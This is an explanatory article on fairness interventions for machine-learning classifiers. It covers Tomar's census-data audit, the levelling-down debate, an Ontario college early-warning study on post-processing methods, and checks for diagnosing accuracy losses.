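Tomar used four of the Folktables tasks, with survey responses from all 50 states in 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2022. Tomar split each task's data into training and test sets in 28 ways. Twenty-five of the splits tested the model on a single state it had not seen, and the other three divided the data by year. Running each split with five random seeds gave 4 × 28 × 5 = 560 combinations, which Tomar calls clusters. The audit compared five methods in each cluster.

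| Method | What it does |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Minimises error with no fairness adjustment |
| Feature mixing | Adds artificial records that blend people with the same outcome from different states or years |
| Protected-group mixing | Adds artificial records that blend people with the same outcome from different demographic groups |
| Reweighing | Weights training records by group and outcome |
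| Equalized odds threshold optimization | Gives each group its own thresholds after training |

The main results use logistic regression. The threshold optimizer used a held-out 25% of the training data to find the thresholds with the highest balanced accuracy under equalized odds, while the other methods optimized plain accuracy. Tomar measured the results by race (nine categories), by sex, and by the 18 combinations of the two, leaving out any group with fewer than 25 people in the test data.

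To study incomplete records, Tomar also hid some or all of the race and sex labels from the methods in ten of eleven scenarios, but always measured the results with the full labels. The table shows average changes from ordinary training, in percentage points. The worst-off group is the combination of race and sex with the lowest accuracy. The gap is the difference in true positive rates or in false positive rates across those combinations, whichever is larger.

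| Method | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy in worst-off group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature mixing | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Reweighing | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Protected-group mixing | −1.0 | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.1 |
| Threshold optimization | −13.3 | −5.7 | −13.3 | −8.7 |

Only threshold optimization narrowed the gap by more than half a point. The other methods kept their accuracy but barely changed the gap.

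### Two measures of the same loss

In the worst-off group, plain accuracy fell by 13.3 points, but balanced accuracy fell by only 3.2. Much of the apparent harm to that group therefore came from a change of operating point. The optimizer reduced errors on the rare outcome by allowing many more on the common one, which lowers plain accuracy even if the model separates the two outcomes as well as before.

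Suppose 20% of people in every group are positive.

| Rule | False positive rate | True positive rate | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate threshold | 5% | 40% | 84% | 67.5% |
| Threshold with the best balanced accuracy | 30% | 75% | 71% | 72.5% |
| Equalized odds with the best balanced accuracy | 35% | 65% | 65% | 65% |

An audit like Tomar's would compare the top row with the bottom one and find a 19-point loss in accuracy, of which 13 points come from the change of objective and six from equalized odds. Equalized odds lowers balanced accuracy by 7.5 points from the best available, but the same audit would find a loss of only 2.5 points, because ordinary training does not optimize for balanced accuracy.

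By the same reasoning, equalized odds probably lowered plain accuracy by less than 13.3 points in Tomar's audit and balanced accuracy by more than 5.7 points. The audit would have isolated the effect of the constraint if it had compared the fair rule with the ordinary model at the threshold that maximizes the ordinary model's balanced accuracy.

The results for each task also suggest that the objective mattered.

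| Task | Accuracy | Accuracy in worst-off group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | −9.2 | −8.5 | −4.9 |
| Income | −9.5 | −13.2 | −13.6 |
| Public health coverage | −11.6 | −10.2 | −11.7 |
| Change of address | −22.8 | −21.2 | −4.6 |

The optimizer lost the most accuracy on change of address, where it narrowed the gap the least. Cruz and Hardt had found almost no gap between white and black people on that task, so there was probably little for equalized odds to correct. When Tomar hid every race and sex label, reweighing and protected-group mixing gave results identical to ordinary training, but the threshold optimizer did not, presumably because it still aimed for balanced accuracy. The 13.3-point average includes these scenarios with hidden labels, so it does not estimate the loss for an institution with complete records.

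### Hidden regression and rerun baselines

An audit that reports race and sex separately can miss harm to a smaller group, such as women of one race. Tomar tested for this by selecting every result in which a method narrowed a gap in selection rates or error rates, between races or between sexes, by at least one percentage point. A selected result counts as a hidden regression if the same gap across combinations of race and sex widened by at least one point, or if accuracy in the worst-off combination fell by at least half a point.

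| Method | Improvements that hid a regression |
|---|---|
| Threshold optimization | 94.2% |
| Protected-group mixing | 65.4% |
| Feature mixing | 36.2% |
| Reweighing | 29.6% |
| Ordinary training, rerun with another seed | 55.0% |

The last row is the baseline, for which Tomar compared pairs of ordinary models that differed only in their random seed. Tomar applied the same test whenever one model in a pair had a smaller gap than the other, and more than half of these accidental improvements also hid a regression.

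The baseline is so high because the groups are small. A typical combination of race and sex had about 160 people in the test data. If a model is 75% accurate for such a group, its measured accuracy varies by about 3.4 points (one standard deviation) from sample to sample, far more than the half-point limit. Reruns also drew different people from the survey, whereas Tomar compared the fairness methods with ordinary training on the same people. A baseline that used the same people would probably be lower, so the optimizer would exceed it by more.

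Nearly all the optimizer's regressions were losses of accuracy. The gap across combinations of race and sex widened in only 13.4% of its improvements, while accuracy in the worst-off combination fell in 93.0%. A method that lowers overall accuracy by 13 points will almost always lower it by more than the half-point limit in some group, so the 94.2% rate mostly reflects the overall loss. When Tomar used balanced accuracy for the worst-off group instead, the rate fell to 74.6%, compared with a baseline of 50.2%.

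One of the audit's selection rules allows only methods whose accuracy is within one point of the ordinary model's. Of the optimizer's 15,147 improvements, 256 (1.7%) met that limit, so an institution applying it would have rejected almost all of them. Of the 256, 61.7% hid a regression (95% confidence interval 53.5% to 70.1%). That range includes the baseline of 55.0%, so the audit found no clear evidence that regressions were hidden more often than usual among the improvements such an institution would accept.

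Tomar also checked whether the loss fell mainly on one group. In each run, the accuracy of the hardest-hit group fell by a median of 7.6 points more than overall accuracy, compared with 5.6 points between reruns of the ordinary model. For balanced accuracy, the gap was 5.6 points, compared with 6.2 between reruns. Tomar concluded that every group lost a similar amount, but the evidence doesn't fully support this, because the results are so noisy that a group could lose several extra points without standing out. On the income task, accuracy in the worst-off group fell by 3.7 points more than overall accuracy, a difference that doesn't show up in the average across tasks.

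One difference did exceed the noise. When the accuracy of the worst-off group fell under threshold optimization, a different group had become the worst-off 73.4% of the time, compared with 58.4% between reruns. An institution that monitored only the group with the lowest accuracy before the adjustment would often miss the group with the lowest accuracy after it.

Hiding labels changed the audit's recommended method in 37.3% of comparisons, less often than rerunning the audit with complete labels and another seed, which changed it in 53.8%. With no labels at all, the recommendation changed 60.2% of the time. Many of those changes were only in name, because three of the five methods had become identical and the audit broke ties alphabetically. Counting identical methods as one reduced the rate to 43.7%.

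### Many groups and small groups

Equalized odds requires a point on the ROC plane that every group can reach. Adding a group can shrink the region that all groups can reach but never enlarge it, so the best common point stays the same or gets worse. Splitting a group has the same effect. If a model predicts well for men of one race and badly for women of the same race, a rule that equalizes error rates only by race can use their average, but one that equalizes by both race and sex has to raise everyone's error rates to match the women's.

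Sampling error makes this worse. Suppose all groups have identical ROC curves, with a true positive rate of 70% at the chosen false positive rate. An analyst who estimates the true positive rate from a sample will get a different figure for each group, and the lowest estimate sets the common rate. The table shows the average common rate that would result, ignoring any error in the false positive rates.

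| Number of groups | 50 positive cases per group | 500 positive cases per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66% | 69% |
| 6 | 62% | 67% |
| 12 | 59% | 67% |
| 18 | 58% | 66% |

With 12 groups and 50 positive cases in each, the method would lower the common rate by 11 points to close gaps that do not exist. It would also create a real gap, because on new data the group whose rate was most underestimated would still have a true positive rate of 70%, while the others would average less than 60%.

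In Tomar's audit, on average, 12 of the 18 combinations of race and sex had at least 25 people in the test data. In some groups, everyone in the validation sample had the same outcome, which makes it impossible to fit a threshold. The optimizer merged these groups with the largest group for which it could fit one, so their members got thresholds based mostly on other people's data.

Excluding small groups from fairness requirements preserves accuracy but leaves those groups unprotected. New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools to report results by sex, by race and by combinations of the two, but its rules let auditors exclude categories that make up less than 2% of the data. Weighting each group's gap by the group's size has a similar effect. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* points out that if the weighted gap may be at most 0.01, a group that makes up less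 than 1% of the population has essentially no protection, however badly the model performs for it.

The number of groups may also help explain why thresholds did so much better in Cruz and Hardt's experiments, which used at most four racial groups, much larger samples and mostly stronger models. Tomar did not compare methods at the same permitted gap, so the two studies do not contradict each other. Logistic regression was not the main cause of the hidden regressions, since a random forest produced them in 93.5% of the optimizer's improvements.

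### The case against levelling down

Tomar calls the result levelling down, a term from a philosophical debate about equality. Temkin's *Egalitarianism Defended* credits Derek Parfit with naming the "levelling down objection" in a 1991 lecture. The objection is that if equality is good in itself, making the better-off worse off is an improvement in at least one respect, even when it helps nobody, which many people find absurd.

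Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, repeat an extreme example in which ten people each need five units of food or medicine to survive, but there are only 40 units. If each person got four units, everyone would die, while an unequal division could save eight people.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell applied the objection to machine learning in 2023. Most group fairness criteria require some rate to be equal across groups, which can be achieved by lowering the higher rate or raising the lower one. Software that closes the gap as accurately as possible will therefore level down whenever that loses less accuracy. People usually object to a gap because it harms the group with the worse rate, and levelling down does not reduce that harm. They concluded that researchers in the field do not measure or report what they would need to justify levelling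 down.

Suppose a hospital's model finds 90 of 100 cancers in one group of patients and 70 of 100 in another. The hospital can satisfy equal opportunity by ignoring 20 of the cancers it found in the first group, but those patients would lose their follow-up care and nobody in the second group would gain any.

Mittelstadt and colleagues proposed "levelling up" instead, which sets a minimum rate for every group. If the minimum were 80%, the hospital would have to find ten more cancers in the second group, perhaps by lowering that group's threshold and accepting more false alarms. The first group would keep its 90%, leaving a ten-point gap.

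This assumes that the hospital can offer more follow-up appointments. If it can't, extra appointments for one group must come from the other. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates the losses that limited resources make unavoidable from the losses that a fairness method adds by changing how many people the model selects.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found signs of levelling down in a commercial system. Under a legal settlement, Meta had changed how it delivers ads for opportunities to make each ad's audience more balanced. The change improved results on the settlement's compliance measures, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the ads. In earlier simulations, requiring the total number of views to stay the same had prevented levelling down, but the settlement did not include this requirement.

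*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* describes a fairness rule that requires equality but also guarantees each group a baseline. If the baseline is what each group has now, no group can end up worse off. But in the earlier example with accuracies of 90% and 70%, no rule based on the existing scores could satisfy equalized odds with that baseline, so the institution would have to improve its predictions or accept a gap.

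### Replies to the objection

Some philosophers accept that equality has value even when it helps nobody. Hertweck and colleagues name Cohen and Temkin, who defend equality as the best account of what justice is, before it is weighed against other values. On this view, levelling down can improve fairness and still be wrong overall. *Total lockdown and fairness towards the sufferer* (2024) similarly argues that levelling down preserves something valuable, in a debate about whether to confine only the elderly during a pandemic.

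Another defence treats equal error rates as a duty. A court may owe defendants of every race the same protection from wrongful detention, even if this makes no one better off. O'Neill argues in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?* that we need to know how inequality can be bad before we can decide where an egalitarian principle applies. A gap in wrongful detentions may express contempt for a group in a way that a gap in the accuracy of film recommendations probably does not.

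Hertweck and colleagues also question whether group fairness criteria describe a just outcome. They treat the criteria as tests of whether a system's mistakes fall unfairly on particular groups. In their example, every student deserves a B, but a biased teacher gives a C to everyone in one group. Comparing the groups' average grades reveals this bias, but it would reveal no problem if the teacher gave the whole class a D. An institution therefore also has to check whether people get what they should.

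Another reply is that the better-off group was never entitled to some of what it loses. In *The Neutrality Fallacy*, Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) argue that existing conditions are not a neutral starting point. If past recruiters were biased against women, a model that learns from their decisions gives men an unfair advantage unless someone corrects it. A man who loses a job offer after the correction would not have had it under fair recruitment.

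### Applying the arguments to the audit

Greater equality could justify only part of the accuracy loss in Tomar's audit, because some of the loss occurred when the optimizer pursued a different objective and did not increase equality. The improvement in equality was also incomplete. The gap in error rates narrowed by 8.7 points across combinations of race and sex but by only 1.7 points between men and women, while the gap in positive predictive value between races widened by 1.6 points.

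The argument about unearned advantage fits the audit poorly. The labels recorded people's reported circumstances, such as income and employment, not a prejudiced manager's opinions. A job that one applicant loses can go to another, but making predictions less accurate for one group does not make them more accurate for anyone else. The worst-off groups, which had no advantage to give up, also lost accuracy. Balanced accuracy did fall more overall than in the worst-off group, and the argument has some force there if the model predicted well for the larger groups only because earlier researchers had designed the survey questions around them.

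Lower accuracy does not always leave people worse off, so levelling down also depends on what they gain or lose from a prediction. In the example with a base rate of 20%, the change of objective and equalized odds together lower accuracy by 19 points but raise the true positive rate from 40% to 65%. If a positive prediction led to help with health insurance, many more people who needed help would get it, but if it led to a tax investigation, many more innocent people would face one. The census tasks involve no such decision, so Tomar's results show that predictions became less accurate in every kind of group, but not that anyone would have been worse off.

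## Early warning scores at an Ontario college

An early warning system estimates each student's chance of finishing a programme, so that advisors can offer help to those likely to drop out. Errors in these estimates affect which students the advisors contact. *Fairness Theatre* tests six post-processing methods on a replica of such a system, using 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario, Canada.

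In this study, "positive" means predicted to succeed, so a false positive is a struggling student whom nobody contacts. A false negative is a student who would have finished anyway but takes up an advisor's time and may feel singled out.

### The college and the replica

Two of the study's four authors had already interviewed 33 staff and students at the college about the real system for *This is not a data problem* (McConvey and Guha, 2024). A data scientist there had built the system with DataRobot, a commercial platform that chooses and trains models automatically. Advisors saw only whether a student was rated red, yellow or green. The data scientist would say only that the model's accuracy was "more than half". A director on the advising side trusted the data team to check for bias but did not know how they did it.

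The researchers could not run fairness methods on the real system, so they trained their own model with gradient boosting. It uses 46 features known at enrolment to predict whether a student will complete the programme in the permitted time. They used half the records to train the model, a quarter to calibrate its scores and fit the fairness methods, and the remaining 42,138 for testing. They treated the finished model as if it belonged to a vendor, so no method could inspect or retrain it.

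The calibrated model was 84% accurate on the test records. The success rates below follow from the other published rates.

| | Domestic | International |
|---|---|---|
| Test records | 24,400 | 17,738 |
| Actually succeeded | 66% | 84% |
| Predicted to succeed | 75.6% | 91.6% |
| True positive rate | 0.921 | 0.981 |
| False positive rate | 0.438 | 0.563 |

Calibration had already changed which students would get help. The researchers had balanced the training data by adding artificial records of failure, the rarer outcome, which probably made the model overestimate risk. Calibration raised the predicted chances of success, and the share of struggling students the model missed rose from 41% to 56% among international students and from 37% to 44% among domestic students. The gap between the two groups grew from 3.9 points to 12.5, which the study describes as a slight widening.

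### Favouring the wrong group

The Ontario version of reject option classification automatically treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one, instead of letting the user name it. It relabelled everyone with a score between 0.4 and 0.6. International students were the smaller group, although the model already predicted success for a larger share of them than of domestic students. The method therefore predicted success for borderline international students and failure for borderline domestic ones, which widened the gap in selection rates from about 16 points to 21.

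The researchers then reran the method, treating the group with the lower selection rate as disadvantaged. The gap shrank to 8.6 points.

| | Before | Favouring the smaller group | Favouring the group with the lower selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic selection rate | 75.6% | 71.3% | 79.4% |
| International selection rate | 91.6% | 92.1% | 88.1% |
| Domestic false positive rate | 0.438 | 0.384 | 0.499 |
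| International false positive rate | 0.563 | 0.582 | 0.462 |
| Predictions changed | – | 1,141 | 1,579 |

Going by the published rates, advisors using the second version would still miss about 510 more struggling domestic students than before, and about 280 fewer struggling international students.

The first version, which widened the gap, would add about 450 struggling domestic students to the advisors' list, along with about 610 who would have succeeded anyway. If a call from an advisor helps, this version would reach more of the students who need one, even though its choice of group looked wrong. If being flagged mainly brings stigma, domestic students would be worse off. The method assumes that a positive prediction is favourable, which is much less clear here than in lending. The researchers acknowledge that neither a group's size nor its selection rate establishes that it is disadvantaged.

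For age and gender, the smallest category also had the lowest selection rate, so the shortcut chose the same group as the alternative rule. A college that tested the shortcut only on those attributes would not have noticed the problem.

The Ontario researchers made the same mistake with a second method, again favouring the smallest group. Lohia and colleagues designed the method to find members of the disadvantaged group whose prediction would improve if the model were told they belonged to the other group, and to give them that better prediction. In their paper, the analyst identifies the disadvantaged group from the social context, such as black defendants in US courts. The method also requires querying the model with altered inputs, which a vendor may not allow. The Ontario researchers trained a logistic regression as a stand-in for the model.

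For residency, this version changed 706 predictions, all for international students and all from failure to success. The international false positive rate rose from 0.563 to 0.773, which implies that about 580 of the 706 were struggling students. The result was the same with 20 random seeds.

When the researchers made domestic students the disadvantaged group, the method changed nothing. They conclude that its thresholds and checks work only for a numerical minority. Another possible explanation is that the published formula subtracts in the opposite order from the original. It gives high bias scores to students whose own group membership raises their estimated chance of success, and the method considers only the top fifth of scores. If the stand-in model associated international status with success, as the base rates suggest, few or no domestic students could qualify.

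### Closing a gap by flagging fewer students

The bias score in the method of Chen and colleagues weighs a flip's effect on the gap against its expected cost in accuracy. For demographic parity between groups 0 and 1, the score of a positive prediction is

(chance of being in group 0 / group 0's share − chance of being in group 1 / group 1's share) / (2q − 1)

where q is the probability that the prediction is right. The sign reverses for a negative prediction.

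Suppose the groups are the same size, group 0 has the higher selection rate, and two students each have a 0.8 chance of belonging to it. The numerator of the bias score is 0.8/0.5 − 0.2/0.5 = 1.2 for both. If one has a 0.6 chance of success and the other 0.9, their bias scores are 1.2/0.2 = 6 and 1.2/0.8 = 1.5, so the method flips the first student's prediction before the second's. The method tries different cut-offs on cases with known outcomes and keeps the most accurate one that meets the fairness limit.

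Chen and colleagues estimate group membership from all of a person's features and use different bias scores for different fairness criteria. The Ontario version used one bias score formula for every criterion and estimated group membership from the calibrated success score alone. Any two students with the same success score therefore got the same bias score and the same decision, whatever their gender. The method could not correct errors about one gender without making the same change for everyone else with that success score.

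With a limit of five points on the gap in true positive rates, it produced these results for gender.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.966 | 0.998 | 0.931 | 0.995 |
| False positive rate | 0.561 | 0.837 | 0.406 | 0.734 |
| Selection rate | 0.878 | 0.963 | 0.770 | 0.914 |

All three gaps between women and men narrowed, and the gap in true positive rates almost disappeared. But the share of struggling students the model flagged fell from 44% to 16% for women and from 59% to 27% for men. The method changed 4,842 predictions. Judging by these rates, nearly all the changes took a student off the advisors' list, and about 3,400 of those students did not succeed. Overall accuracy fell from 84% to 79%.

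The original gap between women and men was only 3.5 points, already within the limit. The method was probably responding to a third category, "unknown gender", which combined non-binary students with those who had not reported a gender. The test data contained 42 such students. The calibrated model had identified 12 of the 18 who succeeded, a true positive rate 30 points below women's. The sample used to fit the method would have contained similarly few. Adjusting for errors about these few students seems to have removed almost two thirds of all flagged students from the list.

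It did not serve the small category well either. All 18 of its successful students now had a positive prediction, but so did 16 of the 24 who struggled, up from seven.

### A constraint that flagged everyone

For residency, the gap in true positive rates was six points, just over the limit. When the researchers enforced the limit strictly, the method predicted failure for every student. This made both true positive rates zero, so there was no gap. Accuracy would have been about 26%, the share of students who did not succeed.

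Chen and colleagues prove that a fair solution exists by using a constant rule, which gives every student the same prediction. A practical fitting procedure needs a criterion besides fairness to reject such rules, and the Ontario version required accuracy of at least 70%. It found no rule that met both this requirement and the fairness limit, so it relaxed the limit to ten points. The gap was already smaller than that, and the method changed only 76 predictions.

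Unequal base rates do not prevent equal true positive rates, although the researchers attribute the failure to them. In another of their results, reject option classification in favour of domestic students met the five-point limit, with true positive rates of 0.948 and 0.957 and overall accuracy still about 84%.

The adapted search is a more likely cause. Chen and colleagues' rule can flip the cases with the highest bias scores or those with the lowest, depending on which group has the advantage. The Ontario version could flip only cases above a cut-off. Suppose that domestic students were group 0 and that the group model predicted that most students were domestic. Predictions of success would then have positive bias scores and predictions of failure negative ones. The method would have had to flip every prediction of success, leaving a prediction of failure for everyone, before it could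 reach the domestic students it had wrongly flagged.

### Selecting half of every group

The quantile-threshold method comes from conformal prediction, a way to measure uncertainty. Conformal prediction gives each person a set of possible answers, which here could be "succeed", "fail" or both. It uses past cases with known outcomes to choose a cut-off so that the set contains the true answer at least, say, 90% of the time. The sets can meet that target overall even if they are always right for a group that makes up 90% of people and always wrong for everyone else. The group-balanced version in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) prevents this by calculating a separate cut-off for each group. It is designed to make the sets reliable in every group, not to equalize selection rates.

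The Ontario researchers kept the separate thresholds but used them for demographic parity. They set each group's threshold near its median score so that the model would predict success for about half of each group.

| | Domestic, before | Domestic, after | International, before | International, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 75.6% | 47.0% | 91.6% | 43.6% |
| True positive rate | 0.921 | 0.629 | 0.981 | 0.500 |
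| False positive rate | 0.438 | 0.164 | 0.563 | 0.087 |

The target caused most of the loss in accuracy. Since 84% of international students succeeded, a rule that predicts success for 43.6% of them can identify at most about 52% of the successful ones, even with a perfect ranking. The method identified 50%. The share of flagged international students who were really struggling fell from about four in five to one in four.

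The method changed 15,485 predictions, more than a third of the total. Based on the published rates, accuracy fell from 84% to 64%. At a college with 15 advisors and 3,000 new students, each advisor would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term, up from about 35.

Demographic parity could also have been met with a target of 82% for both groups, the share of all students for whom the calibrated model predicted success. That target would have left the advisors' workload unchanged and moved some of their attention from domestic to international students. With enough advisors, the longer list produced by the 50% target would have some value, because it contains 86% of struggling students instead of 53%.

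### Methods that changed almost nothing

The counts below show how many predictions each method changed out of 42,138 test records, which accuracy alone may not show. The researchers ran each method separately for each attribute.

| Method | Age | Gender | Residency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared threshold (GetFair) | 1,189 | 942 | 942 |
| Separate recalibration for each group | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Reject option, favouring the smallest group | 1,693 | 1,688 | 1,141 |
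| Bias-score flipping | 0 | 4,842 | 76 |
| Correction with a stand-in model | 86 | 0 | 706 |
| Quantile thresholds | 14,326 | 14,329 | 15,485 |

GetFair searches for the single threshold with the best weighted combination of fairness and accuracy. It lowered the threshold from about 0.50 to between 0.39 and 0.46, depending on the attribute, and accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points. The gap in selection rates between domestic and international students narrowed from 16 to 12 points, because more domestic students had scores just below the old threshold. As a result, about 510 more struggling domestic students were not contacted. When the researchers gave fairness more weight, the search returned to a threshold near 0.50.

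Separate recalibration fits a small logistic regression to each group's scores. The scores were already calibrated, so the new models had little to correct and reproduced almost all the old decisions. The method had a perfect record on gender only because it had no effect there. For groups with fewer than 20 members, the implementation predicted failure for everyone.

The researchers also tried a seventh method, xOrder, but could not use it. It works only for two groups, and their data had three gender categories and four age categories. Even for residency, they estimated that one comparison would take months of computing and more than 100 gigabytes of memory.

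### Fairness theatre

The researchers use "fairness theatre" for adjustments that make the numbers on an institution's dashboard look fairer while the errors affecting students and advisors stay the same or get worse. The term does not imply deliberate deception, and it excludes methods that change almost nothing, since those leave the dashboard as it was.

To detect it, they compare error profiles, or how each method changes the number of students advisors contact and the number they miss. The table below gives estimates of these figures, based on the published rates and rounded to the nearest hundred. About 11,100 of the test students did not succeed.

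| Rule | Students flagged | Struggling students missed | Successful students flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated model | 7,400 | 5,200 | 1,600 |
| Reject option, favouring international students | 8,400 | 4,800 | 2,100 |
| Reject option, favouring domestic students | 7,100 | 5,400 | 1,500 |
| Stand-in correction for residency | 6,700 | 5,800 | 1,400 |
| Bias-score flipping for gender | 2,600 | 8,600 | 100 |
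| Quantile thresholds for residency | 22,900 | 1,600 | 13,400 |

Bias-score flipping fits the term best because it narrowed every gap between women and men by reducing the help both received. The quantile thresholds also improved the dashboard figures, but they produced a list too long for advisors to use. The two methods that favoured international students are different because they widened the gap in selection rates, which a dashboard would have shown.

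The researchers blame procurement for much of this. Public funding fell from 54% to 32% of Ontario colleges' income over about a decade. The researchers argue that the resulting financial pressure leads colleges to depend on vendors whose models they cannot examine. They want contracts to include regular audits and a right to have the model retrained, and they want students to help choose the fairness criteria.

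Procurement explains only some of the failures. If a vendor refused to answer queries, a college would have to use something like the stand-in model. But even without access to the vendor's model, the college could compare selection rates by group before choosing which group to favour, estimate group membership from the features it already holds, and set a target that its advisors can manage. The researchers accept that each failure has a technical explanation, but they regard procurement as the reason a college would be using such methods at all.

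### How far the results apply

The study covers one college, and the researchers could not compare the replica's predictions with those of the real system. They expect the general patterns, such as unstable results for small groups, to recur elsewhere, but not the exact error rates. They wrote all six implementations themselves and adapted several substantially, so the results are weak evidence against the original methods. For example, Chen and colleagues' own version cut the largest error-rate gap between men and women from 23.8 to 6.7 percentage points on a celebrity photo task, while accuracy fell only from 81.9% to 80.9%.

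The data did not include race or disability, and the study did not examine combinations of attributes. Every figure also depends on the college's definition of success, which counts students who transfer to another institution or leave for lack of money as unsuccessful.

The college had also used other warning tools and support programmes in the past, but the researchers had no record of who received help. If an advisor helped a struggling student finish, that student is recorded as a success, and a model that flags a similar student is marked wrong.

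## How to find out why accuracy fell

The Ontario methods failed for several reasons, including a wrong choice of group, an arbitrary target and too few cases, but a fall in accuracy looks much the same whatever the cause. A developer can usually identify the cause with eight checks, which require only the scores, the decisions before and after the adjustment, each person's group and the true outcomes. The checks for coding mistakes come first, because these mistakes make every later result meaningless.

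### Which group gains and which predictions change

The developer should start by comparing each group's selection rate before and after the adjustment, to confirm that the method favours the group it is supposed to help. If the gap between the groups widened, the code may have treated the wrong group as disadvantaged, as two of the Ontario implementations did, or the wrong outcome as favourable. The second mistake is easy to make because standard datasets label outcomes differently. In four of the five benchmark datasets used in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a label of 1 is the favourable outcome, but in COMPAS it means that the defendant reoffended. A reject option routine that assumed 1 was favourable would predict reoffending for more of the group it was meant to protect. The developer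 should specify both the group and the favourable label, then run the method again before investigating accuracy.

Next, the developer counts the changed predictions in each group, separately for each direction.

| Changes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| None | The gap was already within the limit, or the method could not act |
| More positives in one group, fewer in the other | The method moved the thresholds apart, as intended |
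| The same direction in every group | The method is pursuing a different objective from the original model |
| Both directions within one group | The method is flipping predictions at random |

You can also use these counts to check whether the comparison is valid. With two classes, every changed prediction either corrects an error or creates one, so accuracy can't fall by more than the share of predictions that changed. If a method changed 3% of predictions and accuracy fell by 5 percentage points, the before and after figures must come from different models, thresholds or samples.

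### Constant predictions and error rates

A method can satisfy a fairness criterion by giving everyone the same decision, like the lender that refused every applicant. The developer can detect this by comparing each group's selection rate with 0% and 100%, and the model's accuracy with the share of the more common outcome. That share ranges from 54.5% on COMPAS to 87.3% on the bank marketing data that Chen, Zhang and colleagues used, where the task is to predict which customers will subscribe to a deposit. A model that is 88% accurate on the bank data is therefore barely more accurate than one that always predicts the more common outcome. If selection rates are close to 0% or 100% and balanced accuracy is close to 50%, the usual causes are that one outcome is rare and that the method was fitted to maximize plain accuracy. The developer should then weight false positives and false negatives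 by the harm they do and fit the method again.

If the predictions are not constant, the true and false positive rates in each group show which groups lost. A smaller gap between groups could mean that one gained, the other lost, or both. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports these rates for eight fairness methods on five datasets, with 20 runs for each combination of method, model and task. The figures below are its averages for equalized odds post-processing. The balanced accuracy in the last row follows from the other rates.

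| | Favoured group, before | After | Disadvantaged group, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 48.9% | 46.5% | 34.8% | 39.2% |
| True positive rate | 70.4% | 66.0% | 60.5% | 63.1% |
| False positive rate | 33.4% | 32.3% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Balanced accuracy | 68.5% | 66.9% | 68.8% | 67.2% |

Earlier studies of image and text models found levelling down. Chen, Li and colleagues concluded that methods for tabular data are instead zero-sum, because the disadvantaged group receives more favourable decisions and the other group fewer. This is true of the selection rates and true positive rates, but balanced accuracy fell by about 1.6 points in both groups. Whether the disadvantaged group is better off depends on how false positives affect its members. A loan approved by mistake may end in default, while an unnecessary call from an advisor does little harm.

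### ROC curves and scores

Balanced accuracy can fall because a threshold moved or because the method discarded information. To tell which, the developer plots each group's ROC curve and marks the operating points before and after the adjustment. If the new point is on the curve, the method only moved the threshold, but if it is below the curve, the method ignored some scores or flipped some predictions. Small dents in the curve can make this test misleading, so it is better to bridge them with straight lines first, as *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* does to find the best points each group can reach.

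Under equalized odds, the group whose ROC curve is lowest near the new operating point limits the others. Comparing the areas under the whole curves can point to the wrong group, because curves may cross. If one curve is far below the rest, the constraint probably explains much of the accuracy loss. If the curves nearly coincide, equalized odds should reduce accuracy only slightly, so a larger loss probably has another cause. A curve with a single corner means the routine received labels instead of scores.

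The developer then checks calibration by sorting each group's scores into bands and comparing the average score in each band with the share of people who were truly positive. If the model's threshold is 0.5, the developer can test this more directly by comparing the actual loss of correct decisions with the expected loss. Flipping a prediction for someone with score s should lose |2s − 1| correct decisions on average, and the expected loss is the sum of these amounts over all flipped cases. Suppose a method flips 60 predictions of failure for people who each have a score of 0.4. It should lose 12 correct decisions. If it actually loses 30, then 75% of the original predictions were right, not the 60% that the scores implied. The scores were too close to 0.5, so the method treated fairly safe predictions as doubtful. Recalibrating the scores within each group would help the method choose flips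 that lose fewer correct decisions.

The developer should also count the people with scores near the threshold and look for identical scores. If too few people are near the threshold, or many have the same score, the gap between groups is harder to close without losing much accuracy.

The developer should check calibration on data that they did not use to calibrate the scores. *Fairness Theatre* used the same quarter of the records to calibrate the model and to fit the fairness methods. With 42,138 records this probably made little difference, but with a few hundred the scores could look much better calibrated during fitting than they would be for new people. The developer should also judge a method by the output the institution will use. Defrance and colleagues note that methods designed to produce fair labels perform worse when evaluated on scores.

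### New data and small groups

Thresholds may work less well on other people than on the sample used to fit them. To check for this, the developer should fit the method on one part of the data, test it on another, and repeat this with many random splits, using the same test cases for the original and adjusted models each time. Otherwise, an unusually hard sample could look like a loss from the adjustment. If accuracy falls much further on the test data than on the fitting data, the fitting sample was too small for the number of thresholds. If accuracy rises in some splits and falls in others, there may be no real loss to explain.

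The loss of accuracy in percentage points, along with its range across random splits, is more useful than statistical significance or a standardized effect size. Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran each method 50 times and found a statistically significant fall in accuracy in 66% of cases. But random splits of one dataset reuse the same records, so extra runs can make a tiny difference significant without providing evidence about new people. Their measure of effect size can also make a small loss look large, because it divides the average change by the variation between runs. They call anything above 0.8 large, so if accuracy varies by half a point between runs, a loss of just over 0.4 points qualifies.

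Last, the developer should repeat the comparison for combinations of attributes, such as women of each race, and compare each combination with itself before and after the adjustment, because the worst-off group may change. A loss concentrated in one small group suggests that the group's threshold was set using too few cases or another group's data. A similar loss across all groups suggests that the objective or the constraint is responsible.

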